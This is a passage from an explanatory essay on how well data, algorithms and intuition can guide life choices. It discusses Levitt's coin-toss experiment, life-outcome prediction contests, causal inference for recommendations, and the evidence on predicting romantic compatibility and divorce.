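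Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whether or not they obeyed. Only chance separated these two groups, so they should have been alike before the toss. His estimates imply that after six months the heads group was about 0.241 points happier on important questions. Most of its members would have made the same choice after tails, so the coin could not have changed their happiness by changing their choice. The whole difference must come from the 11.2% whose choice the coin swung. Dividing it among them gives

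0.241 / 0.112 = 2.15 points of happiness per person.

Economists call the coin an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that influences the choice, is unrelated to people's other circumstances, and affects the outcome only through the choice. The estimate applies only to people whose decision the coin could change. The table gives the results for important questions, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

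| Important questions | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who changed after heads | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Happiness of changers minus non-changers | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Estimated effect of changing on happiness | 0.55 (−0.42 to 1.52) | 2.15 (0.88 to 3.43) |

The two-month estimate is compatible with no effect. The six-month estimate is large, about one standard deviation according to Levitt (2016), the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*. (The published article describes the happiness scale as both seven-point and ten-point, but it must have had ten points because the six-month average was 7.06.) On less important questions, making a change had no clear effect on happiness at two or six months.

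Other answers were more favourable at two months. People who made an important change because of the coin toss scored 0.46 higher when asked whether they had decided correctly, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right).

In standard economic theory, someone evenly torn between two options should do equally well with either, so a push toward one should not make them better off on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes, though he calls his results "merely suggestive".

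### How far to trust the estimate

The participants were mostly young, male and well educated. Many were fans of Levitt's work, and all were willing to toss a coin over a dilemma. Perhaps such people are unusually slow to make changes they obviously need. Levitt answers that, if so, those who made a change would have been much happier after two months as well. This isn't very convincing, since the two-month estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a gain of 1.5 points.

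Only about 58% of participants who had not named a friend completed even one survey, which also limits the results. Levitt used the friends' reports to learn about people who didn't respond. People who had followed the coin on important questions were 5 percentage points more likely to answer the two-month survey than people who had not, and 7 points more likely to answer the six-month one. He estimates that this difference in response rates accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence at two months and 25–30% at six.

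The happiness estimate would be most distorted if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found no sign of this on important questions, but his six-month check covers only 478 people and has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so it could easily miss a bias large enough to matter. On less important questions, he did find this bias at six months.

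Bias in self-reports seems to be a smaller problem. Someone who has left a partner may not want to admit that she is miserable, but her friends have less reason to pretend. At six months, changers scored 1.34 points higher than non-changers in their own ratings and 1.41 points higher in their friends' ratings. This agreement supports the simple comparison between changers and non-changers, but the sample was too small for Levitt to use the friends' ratings to check the causal estimate.

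The coin had little influence on important choices, so the estimates for individual questions are very unstable. At two months, it had changed the share of people who relocated by only 0.4 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number produced an estimated gain of 56 points on a ten-point scale. The six-month estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is also hard to believe because the average participant was already near 7. For breaking up it is 2.7 points, and for going back to school it is zero. The pooled estimate of 2.15 points is more reliable, but it can't show whether quitting a job is a better choice than moving.

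Even with randomisation, the coin toss could have affected happiness in ways other than by changing people's choices. A woman who got heads but stayed with her boyfriend might feel like a coward, while a man who got heads might feel encouraged even if he never resigned. The calculation divides by 0.112, which multiplies any such direct effect by about nine. If getting heads in itself made everyone 0.1 points happier, the estimate would rise by 0.9 points. The surveys should have reduced this problem by reminding people of their question but not of how the coin had landed, which many had presumably forgotten after six months.

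Even if the estimate is right, staying may not have been a mistake. People stay in jobs and marriages for money, for their children or because they made a promise. Someone who has weighed all of this and remains torn could become happier by leaving but lose something she values as much as the added happiness. Six months is also too short to show how a change affects a pension or a career.

For these participants, changing when truly torn seems to have led to more happiness than staying put. The coin toss was not a good way to decide, since about half of them got the result for staying. The experiment also doesn't show that an informed algorithm would have done better than the participants did, because the coin toss used no information about anyone's job or partner. An algorithm would have to identify which of the people who were torn should leave.

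### The case for gut feeling

Levitt's participants had probably thought a great deal before they tossed a coin. Some psychologists have argued that too much thinking makes choices worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with trained tasters than students who simply tasted and rated it. A second experiment, on choosing college courses, had a similar result. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words.

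Judging jam, however, meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. Taste is a regular cue, and most students have eaten plenty of jam, with immediate feedback. A student who disagrees with a panel of tasters also arguably hasn't made a mistake about what she likes. The experiment gives people reason to be wary of inventing explanations for a preference they already have, but it offers little support for choosing a spouse or a pension by intuition.

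In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues argued in *Science* that people make better complex choices if they stop thinking about the problem and let the unconscious mind work on it. In the standard experiment, participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, one at a time. Some then think about the cars for a few minutes while others do an unrelated puzzle, and everyone picks a car. Across six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated. The BBC reported the idea under the headline "Sleep on it, decision-makers told".

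The two 2006 experiments that found people made better complex choices after a distraction than after conscious thought had only 40 and 30 participants. Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008) failed to reproduce this advantage with 98 students and found little evidence for it across 17 experiments. Supporters replied that the advantage appears only under certain conditions, such as when the facts are grouped by option and the distraction is a word-search puzzle.

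Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore ran a much larger test that met all of those conditions, reported in *On making the right choice* (2015). They had 399 psychology students choose once among cars and once among apartments, deliberating before one choice and doing a word-search puzzle before the other. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that was not statistically significant. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

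They then combined 61 results, including their own. Only 12 showed a significant advantage for distraction, 4 showed a significant advantage for deliberation, and 45 showed neither. The results favouring distraction came from small studies. On average, distraction helped by 0.15 standard deviations, but this fell to 0.02 after they corrected for unpublished studies, which is indistinguishable from zero.

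The theory's failure does not show that long deliberation helps. Students who could deliberate as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people make up their minds while reading the facts, then either recall that decision or look for reasons to support it.

The "best" option in these experiments was the one with the most good features, nine out of twelve. This is an equal-weights formula of the kind Dawes defended. The students had to apply it from memory after seeing each fact for two and a half seconds, and about 60% of them found the right answer, which they could have found every time by tallying the features on paper.

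## What must data show before it can recommend a choice?

In the car experiments, the researchers defined which car was best. The result of a real-life choice may take years to appear, so a rule has to forecast it. This section therefore starts with how well anyone can forecast a person's life from records.

### How predictable is a life?

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 prediction contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children between birth and age nine, and the answers filled 12,942 variables per family.

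The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main carer had lost a job, or the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half of the families, and 160 teams used them to build models. The organisers then scored the models on other families, whose outcomes no team had seen.

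Salganik and colleagues scored forecasts by R², the proportion by which a forecast reduces the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A regression with only four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the other entries. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

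These scores look worse than the validities in earlier sections partly because the scale is different. If forecasts are well calibrated, R² is the square of validity, so a score of 0.19 for grades corresponds to a validity of about 0.44. By Dunlap's formula, the winning model would put about 64 of every 100 pairs of children in the right order. Dawes's equally weighted formula for Oregon graduate students had a validity of 0.48 (an R² of 0.23). Dawes was impressed by about the same accuracy that disappointed the sociologists, because he was comparing his formula with a committee while they were comparing their models with perfect prediction. The Challenge didn't score forecasts by the families' relatives or teachers, so it can't show whether intuition would have done better.

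In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Models with a single variable were nearly as accurate as the complex ones, with a median difference of 0.01.

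The most predictable outcomes were mostly body measurements, such as height (0.62), but they also included household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married (0.63). Scales that combined several questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers (median 0.06 versus 0.02), presumably because chance influences on each answer partly cancel out. A rule for nurses may therefore predict overall satisfaction better than it predicts whether a nurse will like her new manager.

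### Why the forecasts missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's forecast.

No model could have used the events that affected how Bella and Charles (both pseudonyms) did at school, because they happened after the last variable was recorded. Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well when he worked at the dining table. In the term when his grades were measured, he worked in the basement and played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered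 after his mother banned him from working there.

Lundberg and colleagues divide a forecast's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, like the 100 nurses who gave the same answers on the form but were not all glad they had left. Learning error is the gap between the model's estimate of the average outcome for such people and the true average.

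Adding more people to the data reduces only the learning error. Recording more facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but it also makes the averages harder to learn. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The interviews turned up important facts that the survey had missed, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning, but they did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have improved the forecasts much. Lundberg and colleagues expect most forecasts of life outcomes to be inaccurate, whether people or algorithms make them.

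### Bigger records and newer models

National registers offer far more cases than any survey. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) describes life2vec, a model built from Danish records of health, work, income and residence. The model treats a life as a text, with events such as a diagnosis or a pay rise in place of words, and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

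The researchers used a model called life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between yes-or-no forecasts and what happened. That was about 11% better than the alternatives they tested, and they concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data. However, the model did better for people with more health events on record, and medical records are an unusually direct source of information about death. They are less obviously useful for predicting whether someone will enjoy living in a particular city.

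A later contest tried the same kind of model on an outcome that people largely choose. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models were trained on register data for about 4 million people, and others on survey data for fewer than 1,000.

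The organisers scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. On the registers, an established method based on decision trees scored 0.59, while a version of life2vec and a language model adapted to the data both scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did, but it missed a third of those who had one. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates its score, but the survey model was still more accurate when Sivak and colleagues tested it and the best register model on the same people.

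The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model based only on their answers scored 0.64, and most of the submitted survey models failed to beat it. Asking people about their plans can therefore be more useful for prediction than a great deal of administrative data. But the answers still only help predict what people will do, and people can carry out plans that make them unhappy.

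Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was luck. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and the chances of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A model that used age, partnership and intentions reached only 0.86 to 0.94 on survey-sized samples, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. Luck explains some of the shortfall, but better data or methods could still improve predictions considerably.

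Language models have so far added little to predictions of life satisfaction, the outcome that matters most here. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared how well four language models and ordinary regressions predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The regressions were more accurate, and the language models made their largest errors for the least satisfied people. Newer models have long since surpassed these four, which were small, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

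### What a weak forecast is worth

A weak forecast can still improve a choice. Suppose a nurse has k job offers, and her satisfaction would vary across them with a standard deviation of s points. A program scores each offer. The score's validity, r, is the correlation *across her own offers* between an offer's score and how satisfied she would be if she took it.

If an offer's score is one standard deviation above average, the job will on average be r × s points better than average. The highest of k scores is usually well above average, and more so when there are more offers to choose from. Its expected distance above the average, in standard deviations, is m = 0.56 for two offers, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Taking the offer with the highest score therefore beats taking one at random by

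expected gain = r × s × m.

The table gives the gain in points of satisfaction when s is 1.

| Validity across her offers | 2 offers | 5 offers | 10 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

If the nurse's intuition has a validity of 0.1 and the program has 0.3, following the program instead of her intuition gains her 0.11 points with two offers and 0.23 with five, which is a small improvement on a ten-point scale. If the offers differed in yearly pay with a standard deviation of $10,000, and she could not find out the pay in advance, the program would be worth about $2,300 a year more than her intuition when choosing among five.

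The number of options can matter as much as the quality of the forecast. A nurse who chooses among ten offers by an intuition with a validity of 0.15 gains 0.23 points, more than the 0.17 she would gain by using the better program to choose between two. Algorithms may therefore help partly by finding options a person would never have considered. This works only if the extra options are about as good on average as the original ones and the person can get them.

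The formula also assumes that the scores and outcomes follow bell curves and that the offers are independent draws from the same pool. It ignores the time and money spent on getting the scores. If the nurse has already rejected the obviously bad jobs, the rest will be more alike, so s will be smaller and neither method will improve the choice much.

The nurse should also expect to be less happy with the job than its raw score suggests. If the scores vary as much as real outcomes do, the top score of five will be 1.16 points above average, but with a validity of 0.3, the job itself will be only 0.35 points above. If she took the displayed score literally, she could be disappointed even though the advice had helped her. A careful program would shrink its forecasts toward the average before displaying them.

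### Who will be happy, and what would make her happier

The validities from the Challenge shouldn't be used in this formula, because they describe how well a model ranks different people, such as Ana and Beth, rather than one person's options.

Suppose a nurse's satisfaction is the sum of her general cheerfulness, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across nurses, and her fit with a particular job, which has a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that nurses are assigned to jobs at random. A program that measures cheerfulness perfectly but has no information about fit will have a validity of √(2.25/3.25) = 0.83 across nurses, which would have easily won the Challenge. But it gives each nurse the same forecast for every job, so it can't help her choose between them.

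Another program has no information about cheerfulness but predicts each nurse's fit with a validity of 0.3. Across nurses, its validity is only 0.3 × 1/√3.25 = 0.17, an R² of about 0.03. That equals the median in Cantrell and colleagues' study and would be a poor result in a forecasting contest. Yet this program, the one behind the middle row of the table, would improve the nurse's choice. The real models with an R² of 0.03 may well lack this useful kind of accuracy, but we can't tell from their R² alone.

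The nurse needs to know the *causal effect* of leaving, which is the difference between her satisfaction if she leaves and her satisfaction if she stays. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to estimate the missing one from data on other people. But those who left may differ from those who stayed.

### When the better option looks worse

Suppose 100 contented nurses and 100 exhausted ones each choose between a hospital and a clinic. Every nurse would be half a point happier at the clinic. But most of the contented nurses choose the hospital, perhaps because they have friends there, and most of the exhausted ones choose the clinic.

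| | Satisfaction at the hospital | Satisfaction at the clinic | Share choosing the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented nurses | 8.0 | 8.5 | 80% |
| Exhausted nurses | 5.0 | 5.5 | 20% |

The hospital has 80 contented nurses and 20 exhausted ones, so its average is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 5.0 = 7.4. The clinic's average is 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 6.1. The hospital appears 1.3 points better, although both kinds of nurse score half a point lower there. The 1.8-point gap between the apparent advantage and the actual disadvantage is a *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes that arises because different kinds of people chose different options.

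A held-out test would not expose the mistake. The rule's predictions of 7.4 for the hospital and 6.1 for the clinic would also be right on average for new nurses, as long as they chose between the two workplaces in the same way. The harm would appear only when people used the rule as advice. The 200 nurses now average 6.75. If they all followed the rule to the hospital, their average would fall to 6.5, but it would rise to 7.0 if they all went to the clinic.

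Intuition has the same problem. A nurse who sees cheerful colleagues on her ward may conclude that the ward makes people cheerful, and she has no data to check that conclusion against.

The simplest remedy is to compare people who were similar before they chose. If the records include how exhausted each nurse was before her choice, researchers can compare exhausted nurses who went to the clinic with exhausted nurses who stayed, and the half-point advantage appears. Regression, or matching people with similar records, can account for many facts at once. But these methods justify a recommendation only if the records contain every important fact that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If contented nurses stayed because of something unrecorded, such as a kind supervisor, the adjusted comparison will still favour the hospital. Collecting more records of the same kind won't remove that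 bias.

### Using chance and cut-offs

Randomised trials avoid the problem by assigning people's options at random. If a coin toss had assigned the 200 nurses, each workplace would have had about 50 of each kind, and the averages would have been close to 6.5 and 7.0. Random assignment also balances the facts that nobody thought to record, which is why Levitt's coin toss was informative.

A trial supports a conclusion about the average effect on people like its participants, for the outcome and period it measured. Nurses who agree to let a coin decide probably have weaker preferences than most, so the result may not apply to nurses with strong ones. A trial is impossible for some decisions, such as whom to marry, because few people would accept a spouse assigned by a computer.

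Randomising the advice is easier. Researchers could give the program's recommendation to half of a group of nurses, leave the other half to decide as usual, and compare their satisfaction two years later. This would test whether giving the advice helps, which is what an adviser most wants to know and which depends partly on whether people follow it. Lundberg and colleagues similarly argue that policymakers should care less about a forecast's accuracy than about whether using it improves outcomes.

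Such a trial would have to be large. In the example above, with two jobs and validities of 0.3 and 0.1, the program's advantage over intuition was 0.11 points, while satisfaction across nurses had a standard deviation of about 1.8. The trial would need about 4,000 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every nurse who received the program's advice followed it. A trial with 200 nurses would probably miss the difference, so finding none would be poor evidence that the advice didn't work.

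When a school or visa programme has too many applicants, it may hold a lottery, which lets researchers compare winners with losers as they would in an experiment. Some winners turn down their places and some losers get in another way, so the researchers make the same correction as Levitt, and the result again applies only to applicants for whom the draw determined whether they took up a place. The lottery provides no evidence about people who never applied, and they may have had good reasons not to.

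Cut-offs can also help estimate the effect of a choice. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 70 points on an exam. Applicants with 69 and 71 are probably much alike, apart from the offer. If earnings at age 30 rise smoothly with exam scores but jump by $4,000 at 70, the jump is an estimate of how much an offer raises earnings. It can guide a student with 72 points who is deciding whether to accept, but not one with 95, who might do well anywhere. The method also fails if applicants can control whether they score above the cut-off, for example by retaking the exam until they pass, because those just above it would then be more determined than those just below.

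### Effects that differ between people

All of these methods estimate averages, and an average can hide a choice that matters a great deal. Suppose half the nurses in a trial are under 40, and moving to the clinic raises their satisfaction by one point but lowers the older nurses' satisfaction by one point. The average effect is zero, so advising everyone to move would produce the same average satisfaction as advising everyone to stay, but advising only the younger nurses to move would raise it by half a point.

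Differences like this justify personal recommendations, but they are hard to establish. With two groups of equal size, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference *between* the groups' effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, the trial needs sixteen times as many. Researchers may also be tempted to keep looking for differences, and if they split their nurses by 20 irrelevant facts, they should expect about one split to pass the usual 5% significance test by luck.

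It is safer to search for promising groups in one half of the data and estimate their effects in the other half. Causal forests, a variant of the random forest, automate much of this with trees built to separate people who benefit more from those who benefit less. They can handle more facts than a researcher splitting the sample by hand, but they don't remove selection effects. If the data come from people who chose for themselves, researchers must still assume, as with any other adjustment, that the records contain everything important that influenced both choice and outcome.

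Even a perfect trial can't show how many people an option harms. Suppose 60% of nurses assigned to stay are glad two years later, compared with 70% of those assigned to leave. Leaving may have helped 10% of nurses and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40% and harmed 30%. Both possibilities produce the same results, because each nurse tries only one option.

With no other information, a nurse should leave in either case. But in the second case, leaving would be the wrong choice for almost a third of nurses, even though it is the right advice for the group, so anything that helped to identify them would be very valuable. Another question on the form might help, or the nurse's own sense that she would hate the clinic. Researchers could test whether such feelings predict the *effect* of leaving by recording them before the coin is tossed.

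### If everyone took the advice

A trial with a few hundred nurses hardly affects the clinics they join. If a popular app sent tens of thousands of nurses to clinics, the clinics might become crowded and lower their pay, and the half-point advantage could disappear, much as a job opening becomes a worse prospect when many job seekers are advised to apply. The advantage of leaving could also grow, because hospitals that lost half their staff would be miserable for the nurses who stayed, but nurses as a whole would be no better off.

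Researchers can measure such effects by randomly assigning whole towns, so that nearly every nurse in some towns gets the recommendation and nobody in the others does. They can then compare everyone's satisfaction, including that of nurses who never saw the app. This requires many towns, and few employers or governments would run a trial that large for a job-choice app.

Advice that most people follow also makes later data less informative. If nearly all younger nurses move to clinics because the app recommended it, the developers will soon have few recent cases of younger nurses who stayed, so they will have little to compare the movers with. One solution is to randomize the recommendation for some nurses whose two forecasts are almost equal. Those nurses lose little, and their results keep the comparison up to date for others like them.

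## Can data predict who should marry whom?

After Robyn Dawes discussed his simple formulas on a panel, a doctor who had been on the panel told him that few people were interested in who succeeds at graduate school. The doctor asked whether a formula could predict how well he and his wife got along. Dawes thought one might, by subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love.

Dawes's colleague John Howard had worked on a study in which one partner from each of 42 couples counted how often the couple made love and how often they argued. Of the 30 people who said they were happily married, only two argued more often than they made love. All 12 who were unhappy argued more often. Subtracting arguments from lovemaking therefore sorted 40 of the 42 couples correctly, while calling every couple happy would have been right for 30. Like Dawes's formula for graduate admissions,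 this one gives each factor equal weight.

In a later sample of 27 people in Oregon, who rated their happiness on a seven-point scale, the formula's correlation with happiness was 0.40, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.68. By Dunlap's conversion, a correlation of 0.40 means that the formula would rank about 63 of every 100 pairs of couples in the right order. Among 28 couples in Texas the correlation was 0.81. Dawes suspected that this was higher because the Texans rated their happiness after they had kept count instead of before. The counting may have changed the opinions that the formula was meant to predict. One of the Texans decided to get a divorce when she realised that she was fighting more than loving.

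The formula describes how a couple are doing now. It doesn't show that a couple who argue less will become happier, since unhappiness also causes arguments. And it can't help anyone choose a partner, because two people who have just met have no record of either activity.

### Matching strangers

A matchmaking algorithm has to work with what people can report before they meet. To see what it would need to predict, suppose that Tom and Mia go to a speed-dating event where people rate their desire for each date from 1 to 9, and the average rating is 5. Tom is easily charmed and gives the women an average of 6. Mia is popular and gets an average of 6.5 from the men. Tom's rating of Mia should then be about

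5 + 1 (Tom's tendency to desire others) + 1.5 (Mia's tendency to be desired) = 7.5.

If he rates her 9 instead of the predicted 7.5, the extra 1.5 points are the *compatibility effect*, the part of a couple's outcome that comes from their particular pairing rather than from either person's general tendencies. People who pay for a matching service are mostly paying it to find partners with whom this effect is large.

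Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether questionnaire answers could predict speed-daters' desire for one another. They studied 163 students who went speed-dating in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One or two weeks beforehand, each student filled in a 30-minute questionnaire about personality, values, well-being, attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner, which yielded 182 measures in the first sample and 112 in the second. The students then had about 12 four-minute dates each and rated their desire for each person right after the date. The researchers analyzed the answers with random forests, a machine-learning method that can detect combinations of traits nobody thought to look for, such as anxious men being drawn to outgoing women.

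The researchers also built models on the 2005 students and tested them on the 2007 students, which makes this a proper held-out test.

| What the models predicted | Variance explained within each sample | Correlation in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others | 5% to 18% | 0.19 |
| How much others desire a person | 18% to 27% | 0.26 |
| A man's particular desire for one woman | −4.6% to −0.2% | −0.06 |
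| A woman's particular desire for one man | −2.7% to 1.3% | 0.02 |

A negative percentage means the model did worse than predicting the average for every couple. The models predicted who was choosy and who was popular with modest success, but they couldn't predict who would especially like whom. Compatibility accounted for more of the variation in desire than either person's general tendencies did, so the models didn't miss it because it was too small to find.

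The method could also find compatibility when the right data were available. When the researchers used impressions that students recorded after each date, such as a feeling of chemistry, the models explained between 16% and 29% of compatibility. The random forests also found matching effects that the researchers had planted in simulated data. The models failed to predict attraction from questionnaires that people completed before they met.

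The students were all about 19 and at university, so they were already matched on age and education. In a more varied group, an algorithm could presumably predict that most 20-year-olds prefer each other to 40-year-olds. Compatibility might also depend on thousands of tiny effects that would show up only in far larger samples. The study measured attraction after a four-minute date, which is different from suitability for marriage. Two people could feel nothing on a speed date and still be well suited, although they would rarely see each other again to find out.

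The models' successful predictions are of limited use to someone looking for a partner. Tom's choosiness is the same whichever woman he considers, so it can't help him choose between them. Some women are more popular than others, but their ranking is the same for every man. A dating service that relied on popularity would send all its customers to the same few people, who could not date them all.

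### What happy couples have in common

Data may become more useful once two people know each other. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 datasets on 11,196 couples from 29 laboratories. Both partners answered questions about themselves and their relationship, and the laboratories followed the couples for an average of 14 months.

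People's own views of their relationship explained about 45% of the variance in how satisfied they were with it at the time. The most reliable predictors were how committed they thought their partner was, how much they appreciated their partner, their sexual satisfaction, how satisfied they thought their partner was, and how much the couple fought. Once the models included these answers, the partner's answers and both people's personalities added almost nothing.

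The 45% is less impressive than it sounds, because saying "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life" is almost the same as saying you are satisfied. The researchers left out measures of trust, intimacy, love and passion for this reason. When they also removed eight other measures, including appreciation and conflict, the models explained less, but the partner's answers and both people's traits still added only a few percentage points.

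The same views explained at most 18% of the variance in satisfaction at the end of each study, which corresponds to a validity of 0.42. By Dunlap's formula, predictions with that validity would correctly identify the more satisfied person in about 64 of every 100 pairs. Much of this accuracy probably comes from people who were happy at the start and stayed happy. No set of answers explained more than 5% of the variance in how people's satisfaction changed over time.

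That is a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to marry, because most engaged couples already know they are happy and want to know whether it will last.

*Don't Trust Your Gut* advises people to look for psychological traits in a partner and worry less about looks, height or occupation. But in the study, the traits that partners reported about themselves explained only 5% of the variance in a person's current satisfaction. A forecast with that accuracy would correctly pick the more satisfied of two people about 57 times in 100. The person's own traits explained 19%, chiefly general satisfaction with life, depression, negative moods and insecurity in close relationships. So a person who is unhappy in general is likely to be unhappy with a partner too, and a different partner may not change that. But a bad relationship can also make people depressed, and these data can't show which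 caused which. The data also leave out partners whom people rejected, perhaps for good reasons.

### Predicting divorce

The best-known forecasts about marriage come from the psychologist John Gottman, who filmed couples in a University of Washington laboratory known as the Love Lab. In a book quoted by the blog Slate Star Codex, he writes that after listening to a couple for as little as five minutes, he can tell whether they will stay happily together, and that he has been right 91% of the time over three studies.

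One method is to interview couples about their history. Trained coders score how the partners talk about their past, for example whether they recall it warmly and speak of each other with respect. The University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce, marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* (2000) describes a study that followed 95 newlywed couples. Predictions were 87% accurate for the first four to six years and 81% accurate after seven to nine years, by which time 16 of the couples had divorced.

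Most couples in these studies stayed married, so predicting that nobody would divorce, without knowing anything about them, would be right for most of them. The table compares the accuracy of that guess with the reported accuracy. The figures in the first and last rows come from the Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ*.

| Study | Couples | Divorced | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of predicting no divorces |
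|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study published in 1992 | 56 | 7 | 94% | 88% |
| Newlyweds, after seven to nine years | 95 | 16 | 81% | 83% |
| Another newlywed study | 147 | 17 | 90% | 88% |

This comparison is a little unfair to Gottman. Predicting that nobody will divorce misses every couple who does, whereas the Institute says he identified all seven divorcing couples in the 1992 study. If so, his only mistakes were three or four false alarms, and about two-thirds of the couples he flagged did divorce. That would be remarkable if it held up with new couples.

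A more serious doubt is whether these formulas can predict divorce among new couples. In a 2001 paper, Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep warned against predicting divorce without testing the formula on couples whose data were not used to create it. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce*, a later study, cites them and says that none of the studies in this field predicted outcomes before they were known. The journalist Laurie Abraham, quoted in Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions, part 2*, writes that each of Gottman's papers used a new equation, which a computer had fitted after the couples' outcomes were known, and that he never applied an old equation to a new sample.

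The Gottman Institute disagrees, saying that six of Gottman's seven studies began with a hypothesis about what leads to divorce, followed the couples and then checked the predictions, which it calls "true prediction". The two sides may partly mean different things by "prediction". A researcher can decide in advance that contempt is a warning sign and still wait for the divorces before working out how much weight to give it and how much contempt is too much. A held-out test requires fixing the whole formula beforehand, including the weights and the cut-off. In at least one later paper, *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), Gottman and Robert Levenson don't claim to have done this. They describe the model as "post hoc" and put the word "predict" in quotation marks. They built it on the 21 couples, out of 79, who had divorced within 14 years.

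The Institute also argues that blind guessing would have about a one in ten billion billion chance of reaching 90% accuracy among the 147 couples. This is the wrong comparison, because a formula fitted to the answers also picks up chance patterns.

This danger is greater when few couples in a study divorce. Dawes's rule of thumb calls for at least 15 or 20 cases per fact, and when the outcome is yes or no, the number of cases with the rarer answer sets the limit. Seven or 17 divorces can hardly support a formula with more than one fact. Collecting more data on each couple doesn't help. *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation* used 235,200 ratings of emotion from 98 couples, only 17 of whom separated within two years. A simple regression, used as a baseline for more complex models, did little better than chance.

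Even a sound formula would raise many false alarms. Abraham asks readers to suppose that a formula misses 20% of the couples who divorce and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. Among 1,000 newlywed couples, of whom 170 will divorce, it would correctly flag 136 and wrongly flag 166, so more than half of the couples it flagged would stay married.

Newer methods have produced even higher scores, which deserve even more suspicion. *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* reports 100% accuracy from questionnaire answers, but its other measures are close to 97%, which is impossible if every prediction was right. The paper did use a form of held-out test, but such a test can't correct for data collected at the wrong time. One set of questionnaire data in this field came from 84 people who were already divorced and 86 who were married. A model that separates those two groups has learned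 how divorced people describe their marriages, which is much easier than predicting which married couples will divorce.

### Asking before the wedding

Premarital inventories at least collect answers at the right time, before the wedding. PREPARE, the best known, is a questionnaire for engaged couples about topics such as communication, conflict and what each partner expects from marriage. In *Predicting Marital Success With PREPARE*, Fowers and Olson (1986) pointed out that earlier evidence was mostly descriptive and came from small samples, and they presented their own study only as a possible beginning.

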